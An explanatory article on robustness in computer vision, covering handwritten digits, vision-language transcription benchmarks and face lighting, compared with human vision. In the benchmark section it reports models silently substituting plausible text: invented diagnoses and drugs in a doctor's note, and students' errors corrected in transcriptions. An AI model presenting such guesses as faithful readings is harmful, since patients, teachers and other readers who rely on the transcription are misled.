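# Computer vision under changes of lighting, position and framing, compared with human vision

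## What changes in an image when the object stays the same

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that extracts information about the world from images. As Szeliski explains in his textbook, it attempts the inverse of computer graphics, which produces a picture from a description of a scene. One of the oldest tasks in computer vision is object recognition, which means giving an object in a picture the right label, such as a cup, a handwritten 7 or the face of a particular person.

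Recognizing an object is hard because it almost never produces the same image twice. Someone moves a cup, a cloud passes, or the photographer steps closer. Natural variation here means changes in an image that come from ordinary differences in light, viewpoint, position, framing, surroundings or handwriting. It does not include adversarial examples, which are images someone has altered on purpose to deceive a machine. Robustness is how well a system's accuracy holds up under natural variation that leaves the right answer unchanged.

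### The image as a grid of numbers

A digital photograph is a rectangular grid of small cells called pixels, each with a number for its brightness. *Basic intro to digital images*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). A colour photograph needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a picture 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high contains about 6.2 million numbers. A recognition system receives only these numbers, none of which marks where a cup ends and the table begins.

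A made-up row of six pixels can show what each kind of change does. The row crosses a small object with a bright side (0.8) and a duller side (0.6) in front of a dark wall (0.1).

| What happens in the scene | The six pixels afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original row) | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 |
| The object moves one pixel to the right | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 |
| The object turns end for end | 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
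| The lamp moves, and the right half gets half the light | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05 |
| The frame tightens to pixels three to five, stretched to fill the row | 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 |
| A second object (0.5) stands in front of pixels four and five | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 |

When an object moves across the frame, its pixel values stay the same but appear at new positions. Rotating a picture in its own plane has much the same effect, since a half-turn only reverses the order of the rows and columns. Rotating a solid object in depth changes the image more. Tipping a cup towards the camera hides its base and exposes its inside, so rearranging the old pixel values can't produce the new image.

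A change in lighting changes the pixel values themselves. *Seeing*, an online chapter on human vision, describes the brightness at each point of an image as approximately the illumination falling there multiplied by the reflectance of the surface, the share of light it sends back. The camera records only the product, so a grey patch may be white paint in shadow or grey paint in sun. If the whole room dims evenly, every pixel value falls by the same factor, and a program can undo the change by rescaling. If a lamp moves to the other side of the object, different pixels change by different factors, and rescaling the whole image no longer works. This is especially troublesome for faces, whose shading changes with every lamp.

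Cropping an image more tightly removes rows and columns at its edges, along with some of the object's surroundings. Many systems then stretch what remains to a fixed input size, so the object grows and shifts. A second object in front replaces the pixels of whatever is behind it. Image editors create the same effect with a mask, a grid that holds 1 where the new object goes and 0 elsewhere. Each pixel of the result is mask × new object + (1 − mask) × old picture, so only the new object appears where the mask is 1.

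Outside a laboratory, these changes happen together. According to *Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human*, the chance that an object will cast the same image on the retina twice is close to zero, even from one moment to the next.

### Invariance and selectivity

All six rows in the table show the same object, so a recogniser should give them the same label. A measurement or system has invariance to a transformation, such as a shift, if its output does not change under that transformation. But the recogniser also needs selectivity, the ability to tell similar things apart, such as a cup and a bowl or a 1 and a 7.

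Invariance and the ability to tell objects apart are each easy to get alone. A program that answers "cup" to every image is perfectly invariant, but it can't tell a cup from anything else. Average brightness is a more realistic example. It is 0.3 in the first three rows of the table, so neither the move nor the turn changes it, but many other objects would also give 0.3.

In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) imagine a world where each object always produces the same pattern on the retina. Recognition there would require only selectivity, the ability to tell objects apart, and an engineer could achieve it for a practically unlimited number of objects by storing one pattern for each and looking up the answer. They note that machines already far outperform human sight in worlds of that kind. In the real world, the position, distance, pose,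 lighting and surroundings of each object vary, and objects within many categories also differ from one another, since no two dogs have the same shape. They call this invariance problem the crux of recognition.

The six numbers of a row can also be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space of six dimensions, and a full photograph as a point in a space of millions. Each time the cup moves or the light changes, the point moves. All the points that one object can produce form a curved surface called a manifold. A very simple recogniser multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "cup" if the total passes a threshold. This amounts to making one flat cut through the space, meant to put all the cups on one side.

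The flat cut fails on raw pixels or the responses of retinal cells because the surfaces belonging to different objects are tangled, like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. On DiCarlo and colleagues' account, successive areas of the brain's ventral stream (a chain of visual areas running along the underside of the brain) gradually flatten the sheets and pull them apart, until a weighted sum is enough to distinguish the objects. This puts the information already present into a form that a simple rule can use, since no later stage can add information. The account also suits deep networks, whose last step is usually a weighted sum. It was incomplete as an explanation of the brain, because the procedure behind the flattening remained little understood, as DiCarlo and colleagues acknowledged in 2012.

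Some invariances seem harder to achieve than others. *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons* reports that in the inferior temporal cortex, the far end of the ventral stream, tolerance to size and position emerged earlier in each response than tolerance to rotation and viewpoint. Deep neural networks showed a similar ordering. This ordering fits how the image's grid of numbers changes, since shifting an object rearranges the numbers while turning it in depth brings in new ones.

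### Four generations of systems

From the 1950s, programmers wrote rules for what to look for, such as that a closed loop on top of a stroke makes a 9. The main alternative was template matching, in which the program compares an image pixel by pixel with stored examples and picks the closest. This can fail when the object shifts by a few pixels. These early systems could recognize an object despite changes in the image only if their programmers had thought of those changes. John Tsotsos, a computer scientist at York University, says in Nautilus' *Computers and Humans ‘See’ Differently. Does It Matter?* that characteristics of human vision clearly motivated the first proposals of the 1960s.

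**Early learned classifiers.** The next systems learned their decision rule from labelled examples, but seldom from raw pixels. An engineer first designed a feature extractor, a procedure that turned the pixels into more useful measurements, such as how many edges run in each direction in each part of the picture. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) write that for decades this took careful engineering and considerable knowledge of the field. Much of the invariance came from the engineer's choice of features. The direction of an edge, for example, stays the same when the light dims evenly.

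**Deep networks** also learn the measurements, using many layers that each perform a simple operation on the output of the one before. A convolutional network applies the same small learned filters at every position in the image, so when the cup moves, the filters' response moves with it. Pooling steps then keep, for example, the strongest response in each neighbourhood and discard its exact location, which gives the network some tolerance to small shifts. It has no comparable built-in mechanism for changes in lighting or rotation in depth, so it has to learn that tolerance from examples. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and learns how each patch should use information from the others, with fewer built-in assumptions about position. *Foundations of Computer Vision*, by Torralba, Isola and Freeman, dates the deep learning revolution to 2012. Networks were usually trained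 on ImageNet, a collection of labelled web photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes.

**Vision-language models.** These models take both images and text as input, and learn from pictures on the web and the words that accompany them. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and one for text. Each produces a list of numbers, and training makes the lists more similar for a picture and its own caption, and less similar for mismatched pairs. To classify a photograph, a user types in candidate labels and takes the one that matches best. Later models, including the general-purpose assistants of 2026, pass the image to a language model, which answers in ordinary sentences. Pictures on the web cover a far wider range of lighting, styles and viewpoints than ImageNet, but people choose what to photograph and post, so unusual views, such as a chair seen from below,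 are still rare.

### Training sets, test sets and distribution shift

A system learns from a training set of example images. Developers hold back other images as a test set, and accuracy is the share of these that the system labels correctly. An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing. With equally frequent labels, chance is 50% for two labels and 0.1% for a thousand.

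A recognition score means little unless one knows what the test set contains. Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, showed this with a model that should have been too simple to score well. It imitated only the first stage of visual processing in the cortex, using filters for edges at 16 orientations and six levels of fineness, and had no mechanism for handling changes of position, size or pose. They tested it on Caltech101, then a standard test, which had 9,144 photographs in 102 categories. Random guessing would have got less than 1% right. The model got 61% right after 15 training examples per category and 67% after 30, as good as or better than the leading systems they compared it with.

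Pinto and colleagues then gave the model a task that should have been easier, telling cars from planes in computer-rendered images, and varied the position, size and pose of the objects step by step. Accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. More training images hardly helped: going from 100 per category to 1,530 gained 2.7 percentage points at one level of variation. Caltech101 had been easier for the model because people had composed most of its photographs. Photographers tend to centre their subject and prefer certain views, as MIT News noted in its account of the work, and the backgrounds in the collection were correlated with the categories. Pinto and colleagues argued that, for a fixed number of pictures, rendered sets cover the real range of variation better than snapshots do, even though a plane on a background of random noise is hardly a natural image. Their own set left out changes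 of lighting and objects that hide one another.

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images a system was trained on and those it processes later. Test images of a kind absent from or very rare in the training set are called out-of-distribution. The shift can look trivial to a person. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos (2018) describes networks that outperformed people on images with the exact kind of noise used in training but did extremely badly on other kinds, even when the old and new noise were both scattered speckle.

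The most common remedy is data augmentation, in which developers train the system on altered copies of the images (shifted, cropped, recoloured or rotated) so that it learns to ignore the alterations. This takes very little effort, but it covers only changes that somebody thought of and that a program can compute from the original image. For example, a program can darken a photograph of the front of a chair, but it can't recover the unseen back from that photograph.

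### How experimenters test people

Nearly everyone who is shown a clear photograph of a cup and given unlimited time will say "cup", which leaves nothing to measure. Researchers therefore make the task harder and the answers easier to score. In a forced choice, participants must pick one label from a fixed list, even when unsure. They see the image only briefly, followed immediately by a backward mask, a noise pattern that cuts short their processing of the image.

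In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), participants saw a fixation square for 300 milliseconds, an image for 200 and a mask for another 200, then had 1,500 milliseconds to click on one of 16 categories. They could change their answer within that time, and the last click counted. Chance accuracy was about 6%. *Deep Networks Can Resemble Human Feed-forward Vision in Invariant Object Recognition* (2015) describes an experiment that showed each image for only 25 milliseconds, followed by 25 of blank screen and 100 of mask, with a choice among five keys. An experiment in *Humans and deep networks largely agree* (2016) used the same timings, but participants only had to decide whether the image showed a car or an animal.

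The short display also has a theoretical purpose. Signals in the visual cortex run forward from the eye through successive areas and back from later areas to earlier ones. Under the interruption theory, the mask displaces the image before the returning signals can act on it, so the answer depends mostly on the forward pass. Most networks in these studies have only a forward pass. The forward pass is capable in people too. DiCarlo and colleagues estimate that the brain recognises an object in the centre of view in under 200 milliseconds, and scalp recordings pick up signs of identification within 150 milliseconds.

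A human score from a masked 25-millisecond glimpse doesn't measure the same thing as one from unhurried viewing, so a network that beats people in the first condition may lose to them in the second. Fatigue also skews the comparison. As *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* points out, an algorithm does not tire over thousands of trials as a person does.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

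Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, warns against concluding at once that a person and a network see differently because they give different answers to the same picture. He borrows a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one that rests on a surface. They have the knowledge but lack the motor control to show it. Separating competence from performance can also confirm a difference in competence. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the right vocal tract for speech taught one of them sign language, but he never acquired its grammar.

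People and networks each face constraints in vision tasks. The human eye is sharp only at its centre, while a network receives the whole photograph at even resolution. People can describe an image however they like, but a network trained on ImageNet must choose from ImageNet's labels. Firestone observes that one viewer might call Michelangelo's *David* "man" and another "marble", even if their eyesight is much the same. He recommends imposing human limits on machines, machine limits on people, or, where neither is possible, giving each a version of the task that suits it. In practice, this means matching the task, the labels and the time allowed.

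Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) turned similar concerns into a checklist in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. They advise researchers to isolate the property they want to compare, match the conditions for humans and machines, distinguish mechanisms that are sufficient for a task from those that are necessary, test how far a finding generalises, and avoid assuming that machines use human strategies.

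Funke and colleagues' best example of unequal test conditions for people and machines concerns cropping. Shimon Ullman and colleagues had cropped and blurred photographs until most people could no longer name the object. Between the smallest crop that people could usually recognise and the next crop down, the share of people who recognised the object fell by 0.71 on average. For machines, the drop on the same crops was only 0.14, and Ullman's team concluded that people rely on features that machines lack. But those crops had been selected using people's responses. When Funke and colleagues let a network choose its own smallest crops by a similar procedure, its drop was 0.99. The network's recognition also fell sharply, then, but on different crops. People and the network still relied on different details, though this is a smaller difference than the one originally claimed.

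Equal scores can also mislead. In another experiment, Funke and colleagues tested whether people and a network could tell if an image contained a closed outline among distracting line fragments. People scored 88% and the network 99.95%. But the network had not learned a general idea of closure, since its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines without retraining it. People shown white lines instead of black scored 91%.

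Performance constraints could be used to excuse every failure, but Firestone offered a case that he thought no constraint could explain. Kim and colleagues had trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, which is trivial for people, and all nine stayed at or near chance. Funke and colleagues repeated the test with a deeper network pretrained on ImageNet. It reached high accuracy on the same-different problems with 28,000 training images, compared with the million that Kim and colleagues had used. With only 1,000 images, it again did worse on same-different problems than on spatial ones, but people have a lifetime of visual experience, and nobody knows how well they would do without it.

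## Reading handwritten digits

A handwritten digit is one of the easiest objects to give a recognition system. It is flat, with no hidden side, its ink usually stands out against the paper, and there are only ten possible answers. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, gave much the same reasons for choosing the task at AT&T Bell Laboratories, along with its great practical value. Lighting matters less here than in most photographs. Nearly all the natural variation comes from the size and slant of people's writing, the pens they use, the care they take, and each digit's position in the frame.

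### Why templates and rules failed

Early reading machines avoided this variation by restricting what they would read. *Pattern Recognition and Reading by Machine* (Bledsoe and Browning, 1959) mentions devices that needed a special typeface, could read only one typeface, or needed magnetic ink. Handwriting cannot be restricted in these ways. Scientific American's summary of *Pattern Recognition by Machine* (1960), by Oliver Selfridge and Ulric Neisser, was that computers could think but could not yet perceive, although there had been recent progress with letters.

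A small example shows what goes wrong with template matching. Suppose the stored template of a 1 is a column of five dark pixels.

```
template of a 1     the 1, moved     a 7
. . . # .           . . # . .        . # # # .
. . . # .           . . # . .        . . . # .
. . . # .           . . # . .        . . . # .
. . . # .           . . # . .        . . . # .
. . . # .           . . # . .        . . . # .
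```

The program counts the pixels in which an image differs from the template. Moving the 1 sideways by one column turns five dark pixels light and five light pixels dark, so it differs from its template in 10 pixels. The 7 is the original column plus a two-pixel bar, so it differs from the template of a 1 in only 2. If the program accepts any image within 2 pixels of that template as a 1, it will accept the 7 and reject the moved 1. Raising the limit to 10 makes it accept both. Adding a template for the 7 doesn't help it recognize the moved 1, which differs from both templates in 10 pixels.

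One remedy is to store more templates, but five horizontal positions, five vertical positions, five sizes and five slants already require 625 templates for a single style of 1. Another is to centre the digit before comparing it. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, noted that most optical character readers of the time needed this step, and that noise or distortion made centring very difficult. Those machines read faster than people but far less accurately.

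Rules about shape look more promising. "An 8 has two closed loops" is true whatever the 8's position or size. The weak point is measuring the loops. A program typically first converts the grey image to black and white, counting every pixel darker than some threshold as ink. Then it starts at the edge of the picture and marks all the white it can reach without crossing ink. Any white left unmarked must be inside a loop.

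A tiny gap in the ink can break this method. If the pen skips on the upper loop of an 8, the marking spreads in through the gap and the program finds only a loop at the bottom, which is its description of a 6. The digit 4 causes trouble even without gaps, because some people close the top, giving one loop above a stroke, as in a 9, while others leave it open, giving no loop. The programmer can add further measurements, such as the number of stroke ends and crossings, but a 7 with a bar through its stem and an open-topped 4 both have four free ends and one crossing.

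The brightness threshold can make the count wrong before any rule applies. Suppose that, on the scale from 0 for black to 1 for full brightness, a faint part of the stroke has a value of 0.55 and the blurred centre of a small loop has a value of 0.5. No single threshold can keep the whole stroke and leave the loop open, because the centre of the loop is darker than the faint part of the stroke. A threshold of 0.4 leaves a gap in the stroke, while a threshold of 0.6 keeps the stroke but also counts the centre of the loop as ink, which fills the loop in.

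A programmer can fix each of these failures by adding an exception, but each new writer's handwriting causes more. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) concluded in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* that natural patterns vary so much that building an accurate recogniser entirely by hand is almost impossible.

### From the perceptron to the Neocognitron

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s. It learns from examples, so nobody has to specify what each digit looks like. In its simplest form, it compares a weighted sum of the pixels with a threshold. After a wrong answer, the training procedure raises or lowers the weights of the active inputs to move the sum toward the correct side of the threshold.

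But each weight still belongs to one fixed position. If training has raised the weights for the fourth column in the example above, they don't help with a 1 in the third column. Fukushima listed Rosenblatt's model among several whose response changed severely when a pattern was shifted or slightly distorted.

Kunihiko Fukushima, at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, designed the Neocognitron, a network that still learned but had a tolerance of shifts in position built into its wiring. He based it on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's account of the visual cortex, in which "simple" cells respond to a feature at one place and "complex" cells respond to it over a wider area. The Neocognitron alternates layers of S-cells, modelled on simple cells, with layers of C-cells, modelled on complex cells.

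An S-cell detects a feature, such as a short diagonal stroke, in a small patch of the image. The S-cells in one sheet have identical connections, except that each covers a different patch, so together they detect the same feature everywhere in the image. A C-cell takes its input from a group of neighbouring S-cells in the same sheet and responds strongly if at least one of them does. If the feature moves slightly, a different S-cell responds but the C-cell stays active.

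The next pair of layers does the same with combinations of features. Fukushima's example is a capital A, which has a peak at the top and a junction on each side where the crossbar meets the leg. Because each part can move a little on its own, the network tolerates some distortion as well as shifts of the whole letter. After three pairs of layers, each of the last C-cells covers the entire input and responds to one pattern wherever it lies. Fukushima had to compromise on the strength of inhibition in the S-cells, because stronger inhibition helped the network distinguish similar patterns but made it less tolerant of distortion.

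Fukushima simulated the network on a grid of 16 by 16 pixels and showed it the digits 0 to 4, 20 times each, at random positions and without labels. Afterwards each digit activated its own final cell, even when he shifted or distorted it or added some noise. The network could learn all ten digits only with careful settings and a skilful order of presentation, and small changes to either had a critical effect. Fukushima suspected that 24 sheets per layer were too few, but his computer didn't have enough memory for more. He used a small set of drawn patterns rather than a large collection of real handwriting, so there is no error rate to compare with those of later systems.

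### Shared filters and pooling

In 1989, Le Cun and colleagues built a postal-code reader with the same alternating layers, but they trained all of it on labelled digits by back-propagation. This procedure compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for thousands of examples.

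The first layer passes a filter of 5 by 5 weights over the image. At each position it multiplies the 25 pixels underneath by the 25 weights, adds the results and a constant, and puts the total through a function that keeps it within a fixed range. The outputs form a feature map, a grid that shows where the filter's feature occurs. Since the weights are the same at every position, the network has to learn only once how to detect a feature such as the end of a stroke. The postal reader had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 separate weights to learn, and having so few weights also made it less likely to memorise its training examples.

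The next layer averages each 2 by 2 block of values in the feature map, a form of pooling that halves the resolution. The table shows the effect on a single row of eight positions. The filter gives 2 at a vertical stroke and 0 elsewhere, and pooling averages these values in pairs.

| | Stroke at position 4 | Moved left to 3 | Moved right to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter output | 0 0 0 2 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 2 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 2 0 0 0 |
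| After pooling | 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 |

The move to the left leaves the pooled output unchanged, but the move to the right crosses into the next pair and changes the output. Pooling therefore gives only partial invariance to shifts.

LeNet-5, the larger network in the 1998 paper, takes a 32 by 32 pixel image and computes six feature maps. It pools them, computes 16 new maps from combinations of the pooled ones, and pools again. Three further layers turn the result into a score for each digit. At each stage the network keeps less information about where a feature is and more about what it is. LeCun and colleagues illustrate this with a 7, which has the end of a horizontal stroke at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and the end of a vertical stroke lower down. The rough arrangement of these features is enough to identify the digit, and using their exact positions may do harm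 because they vary from one 7 to the next.

### Error rates on real handwriting

For the postal reader, Le Cun and colleagues used 9,298 digits from postal codes on mail that passed through Buffalo, New York. They trained the network on 7,291 of these and some printed digits, then tested it on the remaining 2,007 and another 700 printed ones. It misread 3.4% of the test digits. All the errors were on handwriting, so the error rate for handwriting alone was about 4.6%. A post office can also pass doubtful digits to a person. The network had to reject 9% of the digits to bring the errors on handwriting down to 1%, although this figure is somewhat optimistic because the team tuned the rejection rule on the test set.

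The 1998 comparison needed a larger collection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had two, one from Census Bureau employees and one from high-school students, and had intended the first for training and the second for testing. But the employees' digits were much cleaner, so the test would also have measured the effect of a distribution shift. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two collections, put different students in the training and test sets, and called the result MNIST. It has 60,000 training images and, in the version they used, 10,000 test images. Mixing made the comparison of methods fairer, but it also meant that every system was trained on digits from both the neat and the untidy groups of writers.

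| Method | Error on MNIST | Error after correcting the slant |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the pixels for each digit | 12% | 8.4% |
| Matching against all 60,000 training images | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| Network with 300 hidden units and no shared filters | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| LeNet-1, a small convolutional network | 1.7% | not reported |
| LeNet-5 | 0.95% | not reported |
| LeNet-5, trained with distorted copies as well | 0.8% | not reported |
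| Three LeNet-4 networks combined, with distorted copies | 0.7% | not reported |

In an early use of data augmentation, LeCun and colleagues added 540,000 distorted copies to the training set, which they had shifted, rescaled, squeezed or slanted at random. LeNet-5 then misread 82 of the 10,000 test digits. Some of the 82 are ambiguous to anyone, but people can easily read several others, which are written in a style that was rare in the training set.

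A method called tangent distance achieved an error rate of 1.1% without shared filters. It is a form of template matching that compares two images while allowing for small shifts, rotations and changes of size and line thickness in each. Convolutional networks later reached a lower error rate. In 2012 Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier and Jürgen Schmidhuber reported 0.23% on MNIST from a combination of deep networks.

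### How much came from preparation

The last column of the table shows the effect of a simple correction, removing the slant from each digit. A program works out the digit's main axis and slides the rows of pixels sideways until the axis is vertical. This cut the plain network's error from 4.7% to 1.6%, about the same as the error of LeNet-1, a small convolutional network, on slanted digits.

Each digit in MNIST had also been separated from its neighbours, and LeCun and colleagues rescaled it to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed its centre of mass in the middle of a 28-by-28 frame. Shifted digits, like the 1 that defeats template matching in the small example, are therefore rare in MNIST, which helps explain why matching against stored images gets 95% right. For the postal reader, contractors found the code on the envelope and separated the digits before the network received them. Le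 Cun and colleagues described some of those steps as very hard tasks in themselves.

The affNIST test set takes MNIST digits, gives each a small random rotation, slant, change of size and shift, and places it in a frame of 40 by 40 pixels. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (2017), Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits that were placed at random positions in the larger frame but not otherwise changed. It got 99.22% right on new digits of that kind but only 66% on affNIST. They also tested their capsule network, which explicitly represents the pose of each part of an object. To make the comparison fair, they stopped its training early, when it got 99.23% right on the shifted digits. It then got 79% right on affNIST, still misreading about one digit in five after changes that would hardly trouble a person.

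MNIST-C, which Norman Mu and Justin Gilmer released in 2019, applies 15 alterations to the MNIST test images, including blur, fog, speckle, rotation and a dotted line across the digit. People can still read the altered digits, but convolutional networks were much less accurate on them. Mu and Gilmer also found that several training methods meant to protect networks from adversarial examples made them less robust to these ordinary changes.

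### Separating joined characters

About half of the postal reader's errors came from separating the digits incorrectly. Separation is hard because neighbouring handwritten digits can run together and a single digit can be in more than one piece. The top bar of a 5, for example, is often detached from the rest, so the separation step cuts it off. The problem is partly circular, because the right cuts are easier to find once the digits have been identified.

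The standard solution by 1998 was to propose more cuts than needed, score each resulting piece with the recogniser, and search for the sequence of pieces with the best total score. The recogniser must also reject pieces that aren't characters, which LeCun and colleagues point out is awkward to teach because the right half of a 4 can look like a 1 and the right half of an 8 like a 3. They therefore trained their systems on whole strings, so that a bad cut counted as an error in the final reading. They also described a version that slides the recogniser along the string and needs no cuts. Their cheque reader, built around LeNet-5, was used commercially to read several million cheques a day.

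A network trained on whole strings can learn the spacing along with the characters. Dileep George and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 with CAPTCHAs, the distorted strings of letters that websites use to tell people from programs. They tested a convolutional network that had been trained on more than two million images and read 89.9% of the strings correctly. With 15% more space between the characters, its accuracy fell to 38.4%, and with 25% more it fell to 7%. Wider spacing usually makes text easier for people to read. It also made the strings easier for George and colleagues' own system, which models the outline of each character and looks for the set of characters that best explains the whole image.

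### How people compare

People need far fewer examples than these networks. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum measured the difference in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015), using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Participants saw one example of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character, in someone else's handwriting, among 20 from that alphabet. They were wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with 95% for guessing. A standard deep convolutional network was wrong 13.5% of the time, and one designed to compare pairs of images was wrong 8.0% of the time.

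Lake and colleagues' program did slightly better than people, with an error rate of 3.3%. It treats a character as a sequence of pen strokes and works out how someone might have drawn it, so a different slant or a longer tail is a small variation in the same movements. The result suggests that knowing how people produce writing can replace many examples. Both had relevant experience beforehand, though, since adults have spent years reading and drawing, and the program had learned about strokes from 30 other alphabets.

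People also misread digits. In 1991, Jane Bromley and Eduard Säckinger, also at AT&T, put the human error rate on postal digits from Le Cun's collection at about 2.5%, more than half the error rate of the 1989 network. A quarter of that network's errors came from wrong labels in the test set, and Le Cun and colleagues found some of the other misread images ambiguous even to people. A single digit cut from an envelope is unusually hard to read because the reader can't check it against the name of the town.

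### Vision-language models on whole pages

Vision-language models transcribe a whole page at once and can use the surrounding words to interpret an unclear one. Evaluations usually report the character error rate, which is the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the output, divided by the length of the correct text. It can exceed 100% if the output is much too long.

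*WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with people on 500 handwritten documents, including letters, medical records, tables and formulas. Most were in Chinese, and most of the rest were in English. Neither the people nor the models could look anything up. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 71.85% overall, and people scored 77.09%. On a standard test of mostly printed documents, the leading system scores above 96%.

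Results differed by kind of document, which the overall scores don't show. On running text the best model had a lower error rate than people (24% to 30%), but people scored well above it on tables (75% to 60%) and formulas (87% to 79%). Part of the model's lead on text may come from the scoring. People often wrote a question mark for a character they couldn't read, which always counts as an error, whereas a guess is sometimes right. The human participants were also all native speakers of Chinese, which may have lowered their scores on English handwriting.

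A model's guesses are a problem when nobody can tell them from its readings. One document was a doctor's note diagnosing acute mesenteric lymphadenitis, acute enteritis and terminal ileitis. Gemini 3.1 Pro got only terminal ileitis right. It replaced the other two with diverticulitis and polyps of the colon, and added two drugs and a dose that the doctor hadn't written. The human reader left question marks. In a handwritten copy of a famous Chinese poem, the writer had reversed two characters, and the model put them back in the usual order.

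Zhang and colleagues tried to measure this tendency by using a separate language model to check whether the wrong text in each error was more probable than the right text. They found that 63% to 91% of the models' errors replaced what was on the page with something more likely, compared with 49% of human errors. But the gap comes from tables and formulas. On running text, the human figure was 67%, higher than that of several models, and Zhang and colleagues concede that the notation for formulas inflates the models' figures there, so the individual cases are better evidence than the averages.

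Guo, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *OmniHandwritingOCR*, found similar corrections in schoolwork. Their 77,572 images include material from more than 6,000 mathematics answer sheets, and the reference transcriptions keep the students' mistakes. Several models corrected the mistakes or inserted steps that the student had left out, which would make their transcriptions useless to a teacher marking the work. The models were instructed to transcribe the text and formulas and add nothing else, but they weren't explicitly told to preserve mistakes, so clearer instructions might prevent some of these corrections.

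The 13 systems also had trouble with long derivations. Their lowest character error rate was 10% on Chinese text and 16% on English, but 55% on the hardest group of formulas, which averaged 13 lines. These rates don't represent everyday handwriting, because Guo and colleagues had removed the public images that one strong model read easily. Most of the systems they tested, such as GPT-4o, were no longer the newest by 2026.

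Handwriting in less widely used scripts also remains hard for newer models. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (2026) tested models on Urdu handwriting in a flowing script whose letters join and change shape with their neighbours. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 5 both did better than a specialised recogniser trained on printed Urdu. Claude Sonnet 5 still had a character error rate of about 27%, counting five images it refused to transcribe as complete failures. The test images may have been in the models' training data, which would make even this result too favourable.

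One remedy is to show the model some handwriting with its correct transcription before asking it to read a new page. *Exploring In-Context Learning for Handwritten Text Recognition* (2026) reports that this improved accuracy across six collections in five languages, without any retraining. The samples helped whether they came from the same collection as the page or from a different one. How best to choose them is still unclear.

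## Recognising faces under changing light

Lighting matters much more for a face than for a handwritten digit because a face is a curved solid. A lamp brightens the parts turned towards it and leaves others in shadow. Nearly all faces also have two eyes above a nose and a mouth, in similar proportions. A face recogniser therefore has to detect small differences between people while ignoring the large differences that lighting causes.

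### Shading on a matte surface

The usual model of shading describes a matte surface, which scatters light so evenly that it looks equally bright from every viewpoint. Researchers call such a surface Lambertian, after the eighteenth-century scientist Johann Heinrich Lambert. For one distant lamp of strength 1, the model is:

```
brightness = reflectance × max(0, surface direction · light direction)
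```

Both directions are arrows of length 1, one pointing straight out of the surface and the other towards the lamp. The dot between them stands for the cosine of the angle they form. The cosine is 1 when the surface faces the lamp, 0 when the light runs parallel to the surface, and negative when the surface faces away. The max replaces negative values with 0, because the amount of light a surface receives can't be negative. The formula leaves out shiny highlights, light that bounces from one part of the face to another, and shadows that one part casts on another, such as the nose's shadow on the cheek.

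Suppose a camera sees two patches of cheek, one facing 45° to the left and the other 45° to the right. One person's skin has a reflectance of 0.5 and another person's has a reflectance of 0.6.

| Face and lamp | Left patch | Right patch |
|---|---|---|
| First face, lamp in front | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| First face, lamp 45° to the left | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second face, lamp in front | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Second face, lamp 45° to the left | 0.60 | 0 |

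A template matcher can compare two of these images by squaring the difference at each patch and adding the results. Moving the lamp changes the image of the first face by about 0.15, while the two faces under the frontal lamp differ by only about 0.01. If the program has stored both faces in frontal light and is then given an image of the second face lit from the left, it names the wrong person, because the new image differs by 0.19 from the first stored face and by 0.21 from the second.

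Rescaling the brightness of the whole image can't undo the effect of moving the lamp. It would also erase the only difference between these two people, the overall lightness of their skin.

### Edge maps and other filters

Real photographs show the same effect. Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997), in *Face Recognition*, used pictures of 25 men without beards, moustaches or glasses. They lined up each man's eyes and nose with fixed marks, kept the camera still, and lit him once from the left and once from the right. For all 25, the two pictures of the same man differed more from each other than his picture differed from any other man's under the same lamp.

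Many recognition systems of the time tried to avoid this problem by first converting the photograph into a form less sensitive to lighting, such as an edge map, which marks where brightness changes sharply. The border of the lips makes an edge because lips and skin reflect different fractions of the light, and that edge stays in place when the lamp moves. But shadows and shading also make edges, and on a smooth surface like a cheek these move with the lamp.

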